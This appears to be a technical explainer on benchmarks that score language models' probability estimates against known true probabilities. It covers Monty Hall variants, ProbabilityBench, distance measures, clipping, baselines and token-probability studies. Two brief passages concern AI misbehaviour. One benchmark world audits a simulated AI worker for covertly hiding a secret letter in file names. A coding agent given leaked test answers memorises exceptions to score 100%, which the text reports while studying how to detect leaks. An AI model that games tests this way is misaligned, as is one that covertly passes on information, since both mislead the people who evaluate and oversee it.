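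### Why the Monty Hall puzzle needs a rule for the host

The Monty Hall puzzle is another example of the same problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and a prize is equally likely to be behind any of them. The host opens one of the other two doors, which turns out to be empty, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. What is the probability that the prize is behind the contestant's first door?

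The well-known answer is 1/3. But it depends on how the host chose the door and why the host made the offer:

- The host knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door and always offers a switch. He can do this wherever the prize is, so his action gives no information about the first door. Its probability stays at 1/3 and the remaining door has 2/3.
- The host doesn't know where the prize is and opens one of the other two doors at random. If the prize is behind the first door, which has a probability of 1/3, the opened door is certain to be empty. If the prize is elsewhere, which has a probability of 2/3, the opened door is empty half the time, so this case also contributes 1/3. The two unopened doors are therefore equally likely, at 1/2 each.
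- The host knows where the prize is and offers a switch only to contestants who have already picked the right door. The offer then proves that the prize is behind the first door, so its probability is 1.

Zhu and colleagues include variants of the Monty Hall problem with an informed host, an uninformed host and a host whose offers depend on where the prize is. The contestant sees the same events in all three. These variants can reveal whether a model has memorised the answer 2/3 from the many published versions of the puzzle.

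Their wording of the informed version removes another ambiguity by specifying that the host chooses at random when both of the other doors are empty, and by not revealing which door he opened. Suppose instead that the contestant picked door 1, saw the host open door 3, and knew that he always opens door 3 when it is empty. He would open it whether the prize was behind door 1 or door 2, so each would have a probability of 1/2.

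They ask where the prize is, not whether the contestant should switch, which would test only whether the model knows the likelier door.

### Withholding the rule in ProbabilityBench

Dai and colleagues built ProbabilityBench from three simulated worlds: the review of scientific papers, the credit risk of companies, and an audit of an AI worker for secretly passing on information. A program generates each case in four steps:

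1. It draws a set of factors, such as a paper's novelty and clarity, from a known distribution.
2. It applies a fixed rule that turns the factors into a yes or a no.
3. It selects some of the factors to disclose.
4. It writes the disclosed factors as a short memo.

The complete set of factors determines the outcome, so all the uncertainty comes from what the memo leaves out. Two cases can have the same memo but different outcomes because their undisclosed factors differ. The true probability follows from adding up the possibilities:

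P(yes | memo) = total probability of the factor sets that fit the memo and give yes / total probability of all factor sets that fit the memo

A small example shows how the sum works. A paper's visible qualities give it a score of 2. Its novelty, which the memo doesn't disclose, adds 0, 1 or 2 points with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A random adjustment, independent of novelty, represents the unpredictable part of a committee's decision. It is -1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The committee accepts the paper if the total is at least 4. Each cell of the table gives the total for one combination of novelty and adjustment, and the probability of that combination.

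| | Adjustment -1 | Adjustment 0 | Adjustment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty 0 | 1 (0.025) | 2 (0.20) | 3 (0.025) |
| Novelty 1 | 2 (0.05) | 3 (0.40) | **4 (0.05)** |
| Novelty 2 | 3 (0.025) | **4 (0.20)** | **5 (0.025)** |

The bold cells lead to acceptance. Their probabilities add up to 0.275, which is the true probability that the committee accepts the paper.

The same table gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach with the information supplied. The best guess for this paper is rejection, which is wrong with a probability of 0.275. If the memo disclosed novelty, the best guess would depend on it:

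- Novelty 0: acceptance is impossible, so predicting rejection is never wrong.
- Novelty 1: acceptance has a probability of 0.1, so predicting rejection is wrong 10% of the time.
- Novelty 2: acceptance has a probability of 0.9, so predicting acceptance is wrong 10% of the time.

The Bayes error is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.075. This remaining error comes from the random adjustment, which is not stated in any memo.

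### A paper and a company

The peer-review world works the same way but has eight quality factors, each with three levels worth 0, 1 or 2. The kind of paper determines how much each factor counts. One memo describes a theoretical paper with a true acceptance probability of 0.860, which readers can check using the published rule.

| What the memo discloses | Level | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
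| Sound technical argument | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Evidence rated 3.8 out of 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Clarity rated 3.9 out of 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Partial reproducibility | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Partly developed comparisons | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Conclusions that hold under some changes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Modest changes to existing methods | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Narrow interest | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The paper has 12.0 points and needs 11.5. The random adjustment is a whole number from -5 to 5, so any adjustment below zero leads to rejection. It is zero with a probability of 0.72 and positive with a probability of 0.14, which gives 0.860. (The full rule also rejects any paper with a serious technical flaw and gives bonuses for certain pairs of strengths, but neither applies here.)

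If the memo left out novelty, the true probability would rise to about 0.926, because this paper has the lowest level of novelty and a reader who didn't know that would have to consider that the level might be higher.

In the credit world, the question is whether a company will default within a year. The company defaults if its resources plus a random adjustment are less than its obligations. One memo describes a healthcare company in an economic contraction. The company has strong cash generation, limited access to refinancing and moderate regular debt payments. Under the rule, it has 3.5 units left after those payments. The memo leaves out the company's cash buffer, which could be 1, 3 or 5 units, and the principal it must soon repay, which could be 1, 3 or 6.

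The true probability of default is 0.123. Most of this comes from one combination, in which the company has to repay 6 units and has a buffer of only 1. This combination has a probability of 0.25 × 0.45 and leads to default unless the random adjustment takes its highest value, so it contributes 0.25 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 0.109.

The writers can make a world less predictable by disclosing fewer factors or by making random adjustments more common. The table shows the Bayes error for both methods.

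| What the memo leaves out | No adjustments | Adjustments as in the benchmark | Adjustments twice as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: none of the eight factors | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| Papers: novelty | 0.075 | 0.091 | 0.106 |
| Papers: novelty and technical validity | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.125 |
| Companies: none of the eight factors | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Companies: cash buffer | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
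| Companies: cash buffer and principal due | 0.158 | 0.167 | 0.176 |

### What the examples can teach

A model reading one of these memos isn't given the weights or the threshold, so Dai and colleagues also give it other memos, usually 25 and at most 50, each labelled with its outcome but not its probability.

A model that relied on general knowledge about peer review instead of the rule would estimate the true probabilities poorly. The rule treats every evidence rating from 3.5 to 5.0 as the top level and those from 2.5 to 3.4 as the middle level, so lowering the theoretical paper's rating from 3.5 to 3.4 would drop its true probability from 0.86 to 0.05. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission and the number of figures, and the model has to learn from the examples to ignore them.

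The true probability is the answer a reader who knew the rule would give, and even a perfect reasoner could not be expected to find it from 50 examples. When the memos leave out two factors, the chance that a new paper has the same combination of relevant features as one of the 50 examples is about 3.8%, and for a new company it is about 1.0%. Some of the gap between a model's answer and the true probability is therefore error that the model could not have avoided.

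Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reduce this problem by controlling the examples more tightly. Each of their cases has up to five yes/no features, and the probability of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present. For each number of features, the prompt contains 50 labelled cases, and the share that are positive exactly equals the true probability. If the true probability with two features is 0.70, then 35 of the 50 cases with two features are positive. A model that groups the cases by number of features can calculate the answer by dividing 35 by 50.

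### Turning a case into text without changing its probability

ProbabilityBench calculates the true probability from a list of disclosed factors, but the model reads a memo. The true probability stays the same if the memo adds no information about the outcome and keeps all the information in the disclosed factors.

The small example shows what happens when either condition fails. Suppose the program added a sentence of praise whenever the random adjustment was 1. That sentence would reveal part of the hidden information: a paper containing it would need a novelty of only 1 or 2 to reach a total of 4, so its true probability would be 0.75 instead of 0.275.

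Suppose the memo is meant to disclose novelty, but the program writes "novel" for both level 1 and level 2. The calculation made before the memo was written gives 0.1 for one level and 0.9 for the other. A reader who sees "novel" can't tell the two levels apart, so the true probability for that reader is 0.275/0.75, or about 0.367.

Dai and colleagues prevent leaks by giving the program that writes the memo only the disclosed factors. To prevent losses, they give every level of every factor its own fixed phrase, so that a second program can recover all the disclosed factors from the finished memo. No phrase is contained in another, which avoids confusions such as finding "stable" inside "unstable".

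These restrictions make the memos repetitive. A language model could write more natural ones, but it might describe two different levels in the same way, or its tone might reflect an outcome it had been shown. Dai and colleagues note that freely written text would still have to meet both conditions.

### Checks before using the questions

Several mistakes can make a supposedly known probability wrong or a test less informative than it looks.

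Zhu and colleagues check that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that the probabilities for each question add up to exactly 1, and that the options in the answer file match those in the question. Storing the probabilities as fractions makes an exact check possible. If 1/6 is rounded to 0.1667, six copies add up to 1.0002. Rounding can also change an outcome, so Dai and colleagues calculate review scores in whole tenths. This keeps a paper with a total of exactly 11.5 from falling below the threshold because of how a computer stores decimals.

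A simulation can separately check the formula. With 10,000 simulated papers from the small example, the share accepted should usually be within 0.01 of 0.275. A larger difference would suggest a mistake in the formula or the simulation.

Reversing the options or rewriting a question doesn't create a new problem. The 96 cases in the Intern-Decision set contain 48 different settings, and the 365 items in Sys1Cal-v1 cover 92 problems. A tester who treated every version as independent would be too confident in the results.

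Test questions can also have duplicates in the data used to develop a model. Zhu and colleagues found no exact matches between their 96 cases and the separate questions they used to adjust their model's probabilities. But they note that this doesn't rule out questions with a similar meaning in the training data, which included the puzzle about gold tokens.

**Leaks.** The answers and calculations should be in a separate file that the model never receives. Option order can also reveal the answers, for example if the most likely option always comes last. Reversing the order breaks that pattern.

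The Bayes error can also reveal leaks, because over many new questions no predictor can be right more often than one minus the Bayes error unless it has extra information. When Dai and colleagues deliberately gave a coding agent the test outcomes, one of its programs looked them up and got 100% of the credit cases right, although the memos alone supported an expected accuracy of at most 97.5%.

**Unstated assumptions.** The counts of 800 zors and 200 nifs give a probability of 0.8 only because the question says every object is equally likely to come up. Zhu and colleagues tell the model to "Treat every stated probability, independence assumption, and observation protocol as exact."

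Assumptions are harder to rule out when the model has to learn the rule. In the dataset by Sun and colleagues, a model's answers might reasonably depend on which features are present, not only how many. With five features there are ten ways to have exactly two, so the 50 cases with two features contain only about five examples of each combination. If four of the five examples of one combination were positive, a model that relied on exact matches would answer 0.80 instead of the intended 0.70.

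Sun and colleagues tested this possibility by recalculating the true probabilities assuming the particular features matter. The loss they had attributed to the models' wrong probabilities shrank, so some of the apparent error may have come from a different but defensible reading of the examples.

**Spread.** If every question had a true probability of 0.5, a model that always returned 0.5 would get a perfect score. Sun and colleagues use true probabilities from 1/50 to 49/50. The true probabilities for the peer-review memos that disclose all eight factors are much less varied. Their Bayes error of 0.034 means that these probabilities are on average only 0.034 away from 0 or 1, so the memos barely test how a model handles probabilities near the middle.

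The numbers in each question should also make likely mistakes give clearly different answers from the right one. In the nested example from Sys1Cal-v1, the true probability of A given B is 0.484. A model that ignored B would divide all 122 cases of A by the total of 256 and get 0.477, which is almost the same. If there were 480 cases of A without B instead of 48, the right answer would still be 0.484, but ignoring B would give 0.81.

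## Measuring the distance between returned and true probabilities

When the true probability of every option is known, a tester can score each answer individually, without binning answers or waiting for outcomes. The tester still has to choose a measure that combines the differences between the returned and true probabilities into one number. The choice among common measures can change which of two models scores better.

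### Four measures of the same answer

Write p_k for the true probability of option k and q_k for the returned one. Take again the model that returns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for the bag whose true probabilities of blue, red and green are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Each sum runs over all the options:

- Total variation distance (TV) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k| = ½ (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20
- Overlap = 1 − TV = 0.80
- KL divergence = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k) = 0.6 ln 1 + 0.3 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/3) = 0.22
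- Excess Brier score = Σ (p_k − q_k)² = 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08

KL divergence is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. When there are two options, some papers compute the Brier score from only one of them, which halves the score.

TV is the largest error the model's answer can produce for any group of options. The true probability of "blue or green" is 0.7, but the model's probabilities add up to 0.9. That is an error of 0.20, and no other combination of colours has a larger one. An expected cost computed from the answer can also be wrong by at most TV times the difference between the highest and lowest possible costs. In the earlier example where acting on a red marble cost 9, the model that returned 0.99 instead of 0.70 for blue has a TV of 0.29, and the program's expected cost was too low by 0.29 × 9 = 2.61.

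Overlap equals the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each option, here 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1. Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a smaller one propose tokens. Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that when the models sample tokens at random, the chance that the large model accepts a proposal is exactly their overlap, or one minus the TV between their distributions. If the proposals were marble colours from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the procedure would keep 80% of them: every blue, every red and a third of the greens, because green comes up three times as often as it should.

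### Small probabilities and returned zeros

TV depends only on the size of an error, whereas KL also depends on where the error falls. The table gives four yes/no questions.

| True probability of yes | Returned | TV | Excess Brier score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.087 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | infinite |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 0.036 |

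In the second row, the model assigns zero probability to an event that happens one time in five. In the last row, the returned probability is a hundred times too small. KL is about 180 times as large there as in the row above, but TV and the Brier score are nearly the same in both rows.

An infinite value on one question makes the average over the whole test infinite. Testers therefore clip the returned probabilities, which means moving any value below a chosen floor up to that floor and treating values near 1 in the same way. The choice of floor then decides how bad a zero is. For a true probability of 0.20 and a returned probability of 0, KL becomes:

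| Floor | KL after clipping |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.88 |
| 0.0001 | 1.34 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.03 |

Researchers have used all three floors on decision models. Dai and colleagues clipped at 0.001 for KL, Sharma and colleagues used 0.0001 for log loss, and *OmniDecisionBench* used 10⁻¹². Clipping also slightly penalizes a correct model. With a floor of 0.001, a model that returns 0 when the true probability is 0 gets a KL of 0.001 instead of 0.

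Clipping affects some models much more than others. When Dai and colleagues compared 16 models on ProbabilityBench, clipping changed 1,149 of 42,300 returned probabilities. Of these, 731 came from one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, or 27% of its answers. A different floor could change its average considerably, depending on how many of those extreme answers were wrong. In a separate comparison, clipping changed none of Jev's 18,000 answers.

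Some returned zeros may be small probabilities that were rounded down. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), an analysis of police crash reports with Jev, found that the model's probabilities are multiples of 0.01, which TypeSafe's documentation does not mention. If the interface rounds to the nearest 0.01, a zero could stand for any probability below 0.005. If the true probability is 0.004, such a zero gives a TV of 0.004 and an infinite KL.

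KL also changes if the two distributions are swapped. Dai and colleagues weight the logarithms by the true probabilities, as in the formula above. This keeps the result finite when the true probability is exactly 0 or 1, as it often is in their audit world. Weighting by the model's probabilities instead would make KL infinite if the model returned even 0.01 for an impossible event.

### Which measure suits which use

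The measures also differ in how they average over questions. Suppose every question in a test has a true probability of 0.5. Model A returns 0.55 every time. Model B returns 0.5 on seven questions out of eight and 0.9 on the eighth.

| | Mean TV | Mean excess Brier score | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.064 |

The models have the same TV, but model B's KL is nearly 13 times as large. For small errors, doubling the error doubles TV but quadruples the Brier score and roughly quadruples KL, so a few large errors can determine the average KL or Brier score.

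Felicio measured the consequences in a related setting by comparing 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open language models with the originals. The share of positions where the top-ranked token changed was close to the mean TV, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of compression methods tested on different models and texts, where one method changed at least 10% more tokens than the other. The method that changed more tokens had the lower KL in 11% of these pairs and the lower TV in 1%. The study's reference is the original model's distribution, which may be far from any true probability, but the averaging problem is the same.

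TV suits a report for human readers, since it is in units of probability and relates directly to costs. KL suits uses where a near-zero probability can do harm, such as screening for rare and expensive failures or multiplying many probabilities together. The excess Brier score is at most 2, so no single answer can dominate the average, but it hardly distinguishes 0.01 from 0.0001.

A low KL guarantees a low TV, because TV is never more than √(KL/2). The same bound holds for averages over a test, so a mean KL of 0.02 implies a mean TV of at most 0.10. But KL can be infinite even when TV is tiny, which happens when the model returns zero for an option whose true probability is small but not zero.

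### Splitting log loss into chance and error

KL has a further advantage, its connection to log loss, which testers can compute from ordinary labels. If outcomes follow p and the model returns q, the expected log loss is −Σ p_k ln q_k. Adding and subtracting Σ p_k ln p_k gives

expected log loss = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k) = entropy of the truth + KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and no model can reduce it. For the three-coloured bag, it is 0.898 nats. The model that swaps red and green has an expected log loss of 1.118 nats. The difference of 0.220 nats is the model's KL divergence, which is the avoidable part of its loss.

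The Brier score splits in the same way. For one outcome, it is the sum of squared differences between the returned probabilities and a list with 1 for the option that occurred and 0 for the rest. A model returning the true probabilities would average 0.54 on this bag, and the swapped answer averages 0.62. The difference of 0.08 is the excess Brier score. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) give the general form in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, where the expected loss is a constant that doesn't depend on the model plus a measure of distance from the truth.

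This works because log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the outcome's true distribution. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score.

TV has no such version for labels. If the true probability of blue is 0.70, an answer of 0.70 is on average 0.42 away from the label (1 for blue, 0 for red), while an answer of 1 is on average only 0.30 away. Measuring the distance to the labels would favour the exaggerated answer, so overlap is useful only where the true probability is known.

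With labels alone, log loss can rank models but can't show how much of the loss is avoidable. Suppose a model returns 0.5 for every yes/no question on a test, and half the answers are yes. Its log loss is 0.693. If every true probability is 0.5, all of that loss is entropy and the model's probabilities are perfect. If half the true probabilities are 0.9 and half are 0.1, the entropy is only 0.325, and the model could have avoided the other 0.368.

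Popordanoska and colleagues split expected loss into a calibration term and a remainder they call refinement, without using true probabilities. The calibration term measures departures from full calibration, and they describe such terms as notoriously difficult to estimate. Even a perfect estimate of the calibration term would leave out part of the error. For the model that returned 0.70 for both the 55-blue and the 85-blue bag, the calibration term is zero and the refinement is 0.611 nats. The average entropy of the two bags is 0.555 nats, so the refinement term includes 0.055 nats of avoidable loss as well as the loss due to chance.

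Knowing the true probabilities also means a tester needs less data. If the true probability is 0.70, a model that returns 0.65 has a KL divergence of 0.0056, which is the expected difference in log loss between it and a model that returns 0.70. The tester can calculate this difference from one question if the true probability is known. Estimating it from outcomes would take about 1,300 labels before the margin of error fell to the size of the difference, because individual outcomes vary so much.

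### Expected accuracy and its ceiling

A model's expected accuracy can also be computed from the true probabilities, as the average true probability of the option it ranks first. The maximum expected accuracy is the average of the highest true probability on each question, which equals one minus the Bayes error. For the 70-blue bag the maximum is 0.70, and the models that return 0.55, 0.70 and 0.99 for blue all reach it.

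Measured accuracy can exceed the ceiling by luck. Over 100 draws from this bag, a model that always picks blue has about a one in six chance of being right on 75 or more. Expected accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, even on a small test, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes of the draws.

Dai and colleagues show the difference with programs that a coding agent wrote for their audit world, where an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter at a certain place in a file name. The letter can also be there by accident, so when it is there, the true probability that the worker hid it is 26/27, or 0.963. One program, written from 50 labelled examples, recovered the rule completely. On its 500 test cases, its expected accuracy equalled the ceiling of 98.1%, while its measured accuracy was 97.8%.

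The agent wrote another program with access to the test answers. It used the same rule but answered "no" in eleven listed cases where the letter matched by accident, and its measured accuracy was 100%. But a reader of the memo should still answer "yes" in all eleven, so each memorised exception lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.963 − 0.037 = 0.926. Together, the eleven exceptions lower expected accuracy over the 500 cases by two percentage points, from the ceiling of 98.2% to 96.2%.

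### What a constant answer would score

The marble model had an overlap as high as 0.80 even though it swapped the chances of red and green. Whether an average overlap is good depends on the questions. If the true probabilities of yes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that ignores the question and always returns 0.5 is wrong by 0.25 on average, so its average overlap is 0.75. A model that returned random numbers between 0 and 1 would get 0.67. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, always returning 0.5 would give an average overlap of 0.95, and if they were all 0 or 1, it would give 0.50.

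A tester should therefore publish the score of the best constant answer on the same questions. The best constant is the median of the true probabilities for TV, and the mean for KL and the Brier score. On the evenly spread questions, a model with an overlap of 0.90 has a TV of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the constant, so its error is 60% lower. Porcedda, who calls overlap "soft accuracy", reports mean overlaps on Sys1Cal-v1 without this baseline, but anyone with the dataset can compute it.

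For KL, the constant's score follows from two entropies. The mean KL of always returning the overall share of yes answers is the entropy of that share minus the average entropy of the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues publish the figures needed to work this out. For the middle of their three difficulty settings, the results are:

| World | Overall share of yes | Mean KL of always returning it |
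|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.241 | 0.36 |
| Covert transfer (the audit) | 0.500 | 0.47 |
| Credit risk | 0.211 | 0.30 |

These constants are perfectly calibrated but carry no information about any single case. A model with a higher KL than theirs would have done better to ignore the memo and return the overall share. This was true of the language model GPT-5.6 Luna in peer review with 50 examples, where its KL was 0.411.

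Accuracy needs the same check. Sharma and colleagues report that always choosing the most common ticket priority would be right 34% of the time. Two versions of LAYA, a small open decision model, were right 34% to 38% of the time, so they had barely applied the rule for assigning priorities.

### Plots and signed errors

A single average also hides whether the returned probabilities are too high or too low, which a plot of returned against true probability shows. Each question is one point, with its true probability on the horizontal axis and the returned probability on the vertical axis. The point lies on the diagonal if the two are equal. A reliability diagram has the same diagonal, but each of its points is the average of a bin.

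Different faults leave different patterns:

- Points above the diagonal everywhere mean that the model returns too much probability for yes.
- Points above it on the right and below it on the left mean that the model exaggerates.
- The opposite pattern means that the model stays too close to 0.5.
- A wide cloud around the diagonal means that the errors have no common direction.

If the points lie close to a rising curve, a developer can correct the model's probabilities with one formula that maps each returned probability to the true one. If the points are widely scattered, no such formula can correct them, because questions with the same returned probability have different true probabilities.

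The signed error, q − p, measures how far the returned probability is above or below the true one. For the model that squares the true odds, the signed errors at true probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are +0.14, 0 and −0.14. These average to zero, even though the mean TV is 0.094. Averaging separately over low and high true probabilities shows that the model pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1.

When a question has several options, the signed errors across them add up to zero, because both distributions add up to 1. The tester therefore has to pick one option per question before averaging, such as the one the model ranks first. A positive average for that option means overconfidence.

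### Averaging repeated answers before scoring

Some models return different probabilities when a program sends the same question twice. Porcedda sent every item ten times, averaged the ten probabilities and calculated TV from the average. This measures the model's typical answer well, but a program that asks only once can get a much worse answer.

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and a model returns 0.2 five times and 0.8 five times. The average answer is 0.5, so its TV is zero, even though each answer is off by 0.3. If all ten answers had been between 0.6 and 0.8, the TV of the average answer would have equaled the average TV of the individual answers, because errors cancel only when they fall on both sides of the true probability.

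For squared error the hidden part has an exact size:

mean squared error of single answers = squared error of the average answer + variance of the answers

In the example, this is 0.09 = 0 + 0.09. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) extends this bias-variance split to proper scoring rules in general. A tester who has already collected ten answers can report both the average of their individual scores and the score of the averaged answer. Dai and colleagues score one answer per case, so their KL figures include the variation between answers.

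### Using known probabilities to test the measuring tools

On real data, testers have to estimate calibration errors and Bayes errors from labels and can't check the estimates. Dai and colleagues ran several such estimators on ProbabilityBench, where they could compare the estimates with the known true values.

**Calibration in subgroups.** A model can be calibrated over all papers but not over theoretical papers. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. Dai and colleagues used 53 groups of papers and 45 groups of companies, plus the whole population. Within each group, they sorted the cases into ten bins by returned probability. For each bin, they subtracted the sum of the returned probabilities from the number of yes labels and divided the result by the number of cases in the whole sample. The estimated error is the largest of these values, ignoring sign.

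They then entered the true probabilities as if a model had returned them. The correct result is zero, but chance made the estimate positive at every sample size in both worlds. In a sample of 1,000 cases, a bin with 100 cases and a true probability of 0.5 will often have 45 or 55 yes labels instead of 50, a difference of 0.005. The estimator takes the largest of several hundred such differences. The estimates shrank as the samples grew, so a small positive value on a real benchmark may be due to sampling alone. Sharma and colleagues use a null ECE to address the same problem in ordinary calibration tests.

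**Bayes error from similar cases.** One way to estimate the Bayes error is to predict each case's label from the most similar labelled case and count the mistakes. With unlimited data, the share of mistakes, e, is at least the Bayes error, and a formula turns it into a lower limit:

lower limit = (1 − √(1 − 2e)) / 2

If every case has a true probability of 0.9, the Bayes error is 0.10. Two cases with the same features then have different labels 18% of the time, and the formula returns exactly 0.10. But if the sample is too small to contain close matches, the most similar case may differ in something important. If this raises the rate of differing labels to 30%, the supposed lower limit becomes 0.18, well above the true Bayes error.

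Dai and colleagues found errors of this kind. With 4,000 cases, the range between the estimated limits often lay entirely above the true Bayes error, especially when the cases disclosed all eight factors. Larger samples reduced the error only slowly. Removing irrelevant details, such as page counts, lowered the estimates in that setting, but they remained too high. On a real benchmark, an estimate that is too high makes a model look closer to the best possible accuracy than it is.

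**Several labels per question.** Some datasets collect labels from several people for each question, and a tester might take the share of yes labels as the true probability. Dai and colleagues tested how well the distribution of these shares matches the distribution of true probabilities, using between 1 and 50 independent labels per case. If every true probability is 0.5 and each case has two labels, the shares are 0, 0.5 and 1 in a ratio of 1 to 2 to 1. Half the cases then appear certain when none are. Collecting more cases doesn't remove this error. In the experiment, when each case had few labels, a method could closely match the observed shares and still be far from the true probabilities. The gap narrowed only as the number of labels per case grew.

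## Language models on stated chances: token probabilities and sampled answers

In the simplest test with known probabilities, the prompt gives the chances, for example by describing a bag of marbles and a random draw. The tester compares the chance of each colour with the model's token probabilities, or with the share of each colour over many separate answers. In experiments on models from 2023 to 2025, the model's distribution was usually far from the true one. The newest of those models came out in the second half of 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap is a fault, because a model that always names the most likely colour is making the best possible guess.

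### Token probabilities for a random draw

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, built three sets of prompts that stop just before the answer:

- Colours: 165,000 prompts about random draws of marbles, shirts and similar objects in two colours.
- Word problems: 33,600 prompts with a story, such as lightning striking one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars.
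- Number ranges: 4,500 prompts about picking a whole number at random from a short range, such as 2 to 4.

They read the probability of each possible next word from 12 models released in 2023 and 2024, counting variants such as "red" and "Red" together. For eight of the models, they compared the base version, trained only to continue text, with an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They also explicitly told the instruction-tuned models to produce words with probabilities that match the numbers in the prompt.

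One prompt describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, so the true probability of drawing red is 99/197, just over 0.50. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave red a probability of 0.997, which puts its distribution at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.49 from the true one.

Lovering and colleagues report errors as Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one distribution has to move to become another. In their worked example with two colours, the distance equals √2 times the total variation distance (TV) when the model puts all its probability on those colours. Dividing the reported errors by √2 therefore gives the mean TV for models that meet this condition, and for some simple rules that ignore most of the prompt.

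| Source of the probabilities, colour prompts | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Rule: always 0.7 for the more numerous colour | 0.11 |
| Rule: random probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 27B | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.30 |
| Rule: always 1 for the more numerous colour | 0.33 |
| Rule: always 1 for the colour named first | 0.50 |

None of the 12 models did better on the colour prompts than the rule that returns random probabilities. That rule does well because its probabilities always stay near the middle, whereas the models' main error was giving probabilities that were too extreme. The true distributions for these prompts have an average entropy of 0.81 bits, and GPT-4o's answers had 0.61 bits less.

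Instruction tuning seems to cause much of this. On the colour prompts it lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 bits, but the comparison is shaky because the base models put only 0.30 to 0.54 of their probability on the two colours. The number ranges give firmer evidence because the base models put at least 0.82 of their probability on valid numbers. The base models gave their top number an average probability of 0.28 and the instruction-tuned models 0.66, compared with a correct value of 0.23.

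### How names, order and wording change the answer

Besides being exaggerated, the models' probabilities could depend on the order in which the prompt named the colours. Each pair of colours appeared with 100 combinations of numbers, and the first colour was more numerous in half of them. When the prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 cases, even when white marbles outnumbered purple ones. When the prompt named white first, the model tended to favour the more numerous colour. The pattern varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, often favoured whichever option came second.

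How common the numbers are in ordinary text may also matter. Lovering and colleagues counted how often each number appears in a public collection of 3 trillion tokens. On the colour prompts, base models made larger errors when the two numbers differed more in how common they were, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. The GPT models made smaller errors when the difference was larger, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.61. These correlations don't show that frequency causes the errors. A model that always favours the larger number makes smaller errors when the two numbers are far apart, and such pairs probably also differ more in how common they are.

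Everyday requests for something random often don't state the chances. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave ten such requests to GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) and DeepSeek-Chat, asking each one five times in plain form and five times with an added cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". The table gives the average probability of the answer the model chose.

| Request | True probability of each answer | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, with cue | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, with cue |
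|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |
| Pick a bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.872 | 0.7 |

For both models, every coin landed heads and every die landed on 4. The cue usually brought GPT-4.1 closer to the true probability, but it made DeepSeek choose the seven of hearts almost every time.

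The size of the excess matters more than its direction, because any uneven distribution raises the average probability of the chosen answer. Five answers per prompt is also a small sample. DeepSeek rolled a 4 in all ten die trials, which would happen less than once in 2,000 attempts if the returned probabilities of about 0.3 and 0.59 were correct. The probabilities the service returned may therefore not be the ones that determined its answers.

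A prompt can also describe a die roll instead of requesting one. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, used texts that end in "The die lands on face number". For a later revision, they tested ten open models, the newest from July 2025. Llama 3.3 70B gave each face a probability close to 1/6. The two studies used different models, so wording alone may not explain the contrast with GPT-4.1, which gave a single face 0.92. But the result shows that an instruction-tuned model can have nearly correct token probabilities for a random event.

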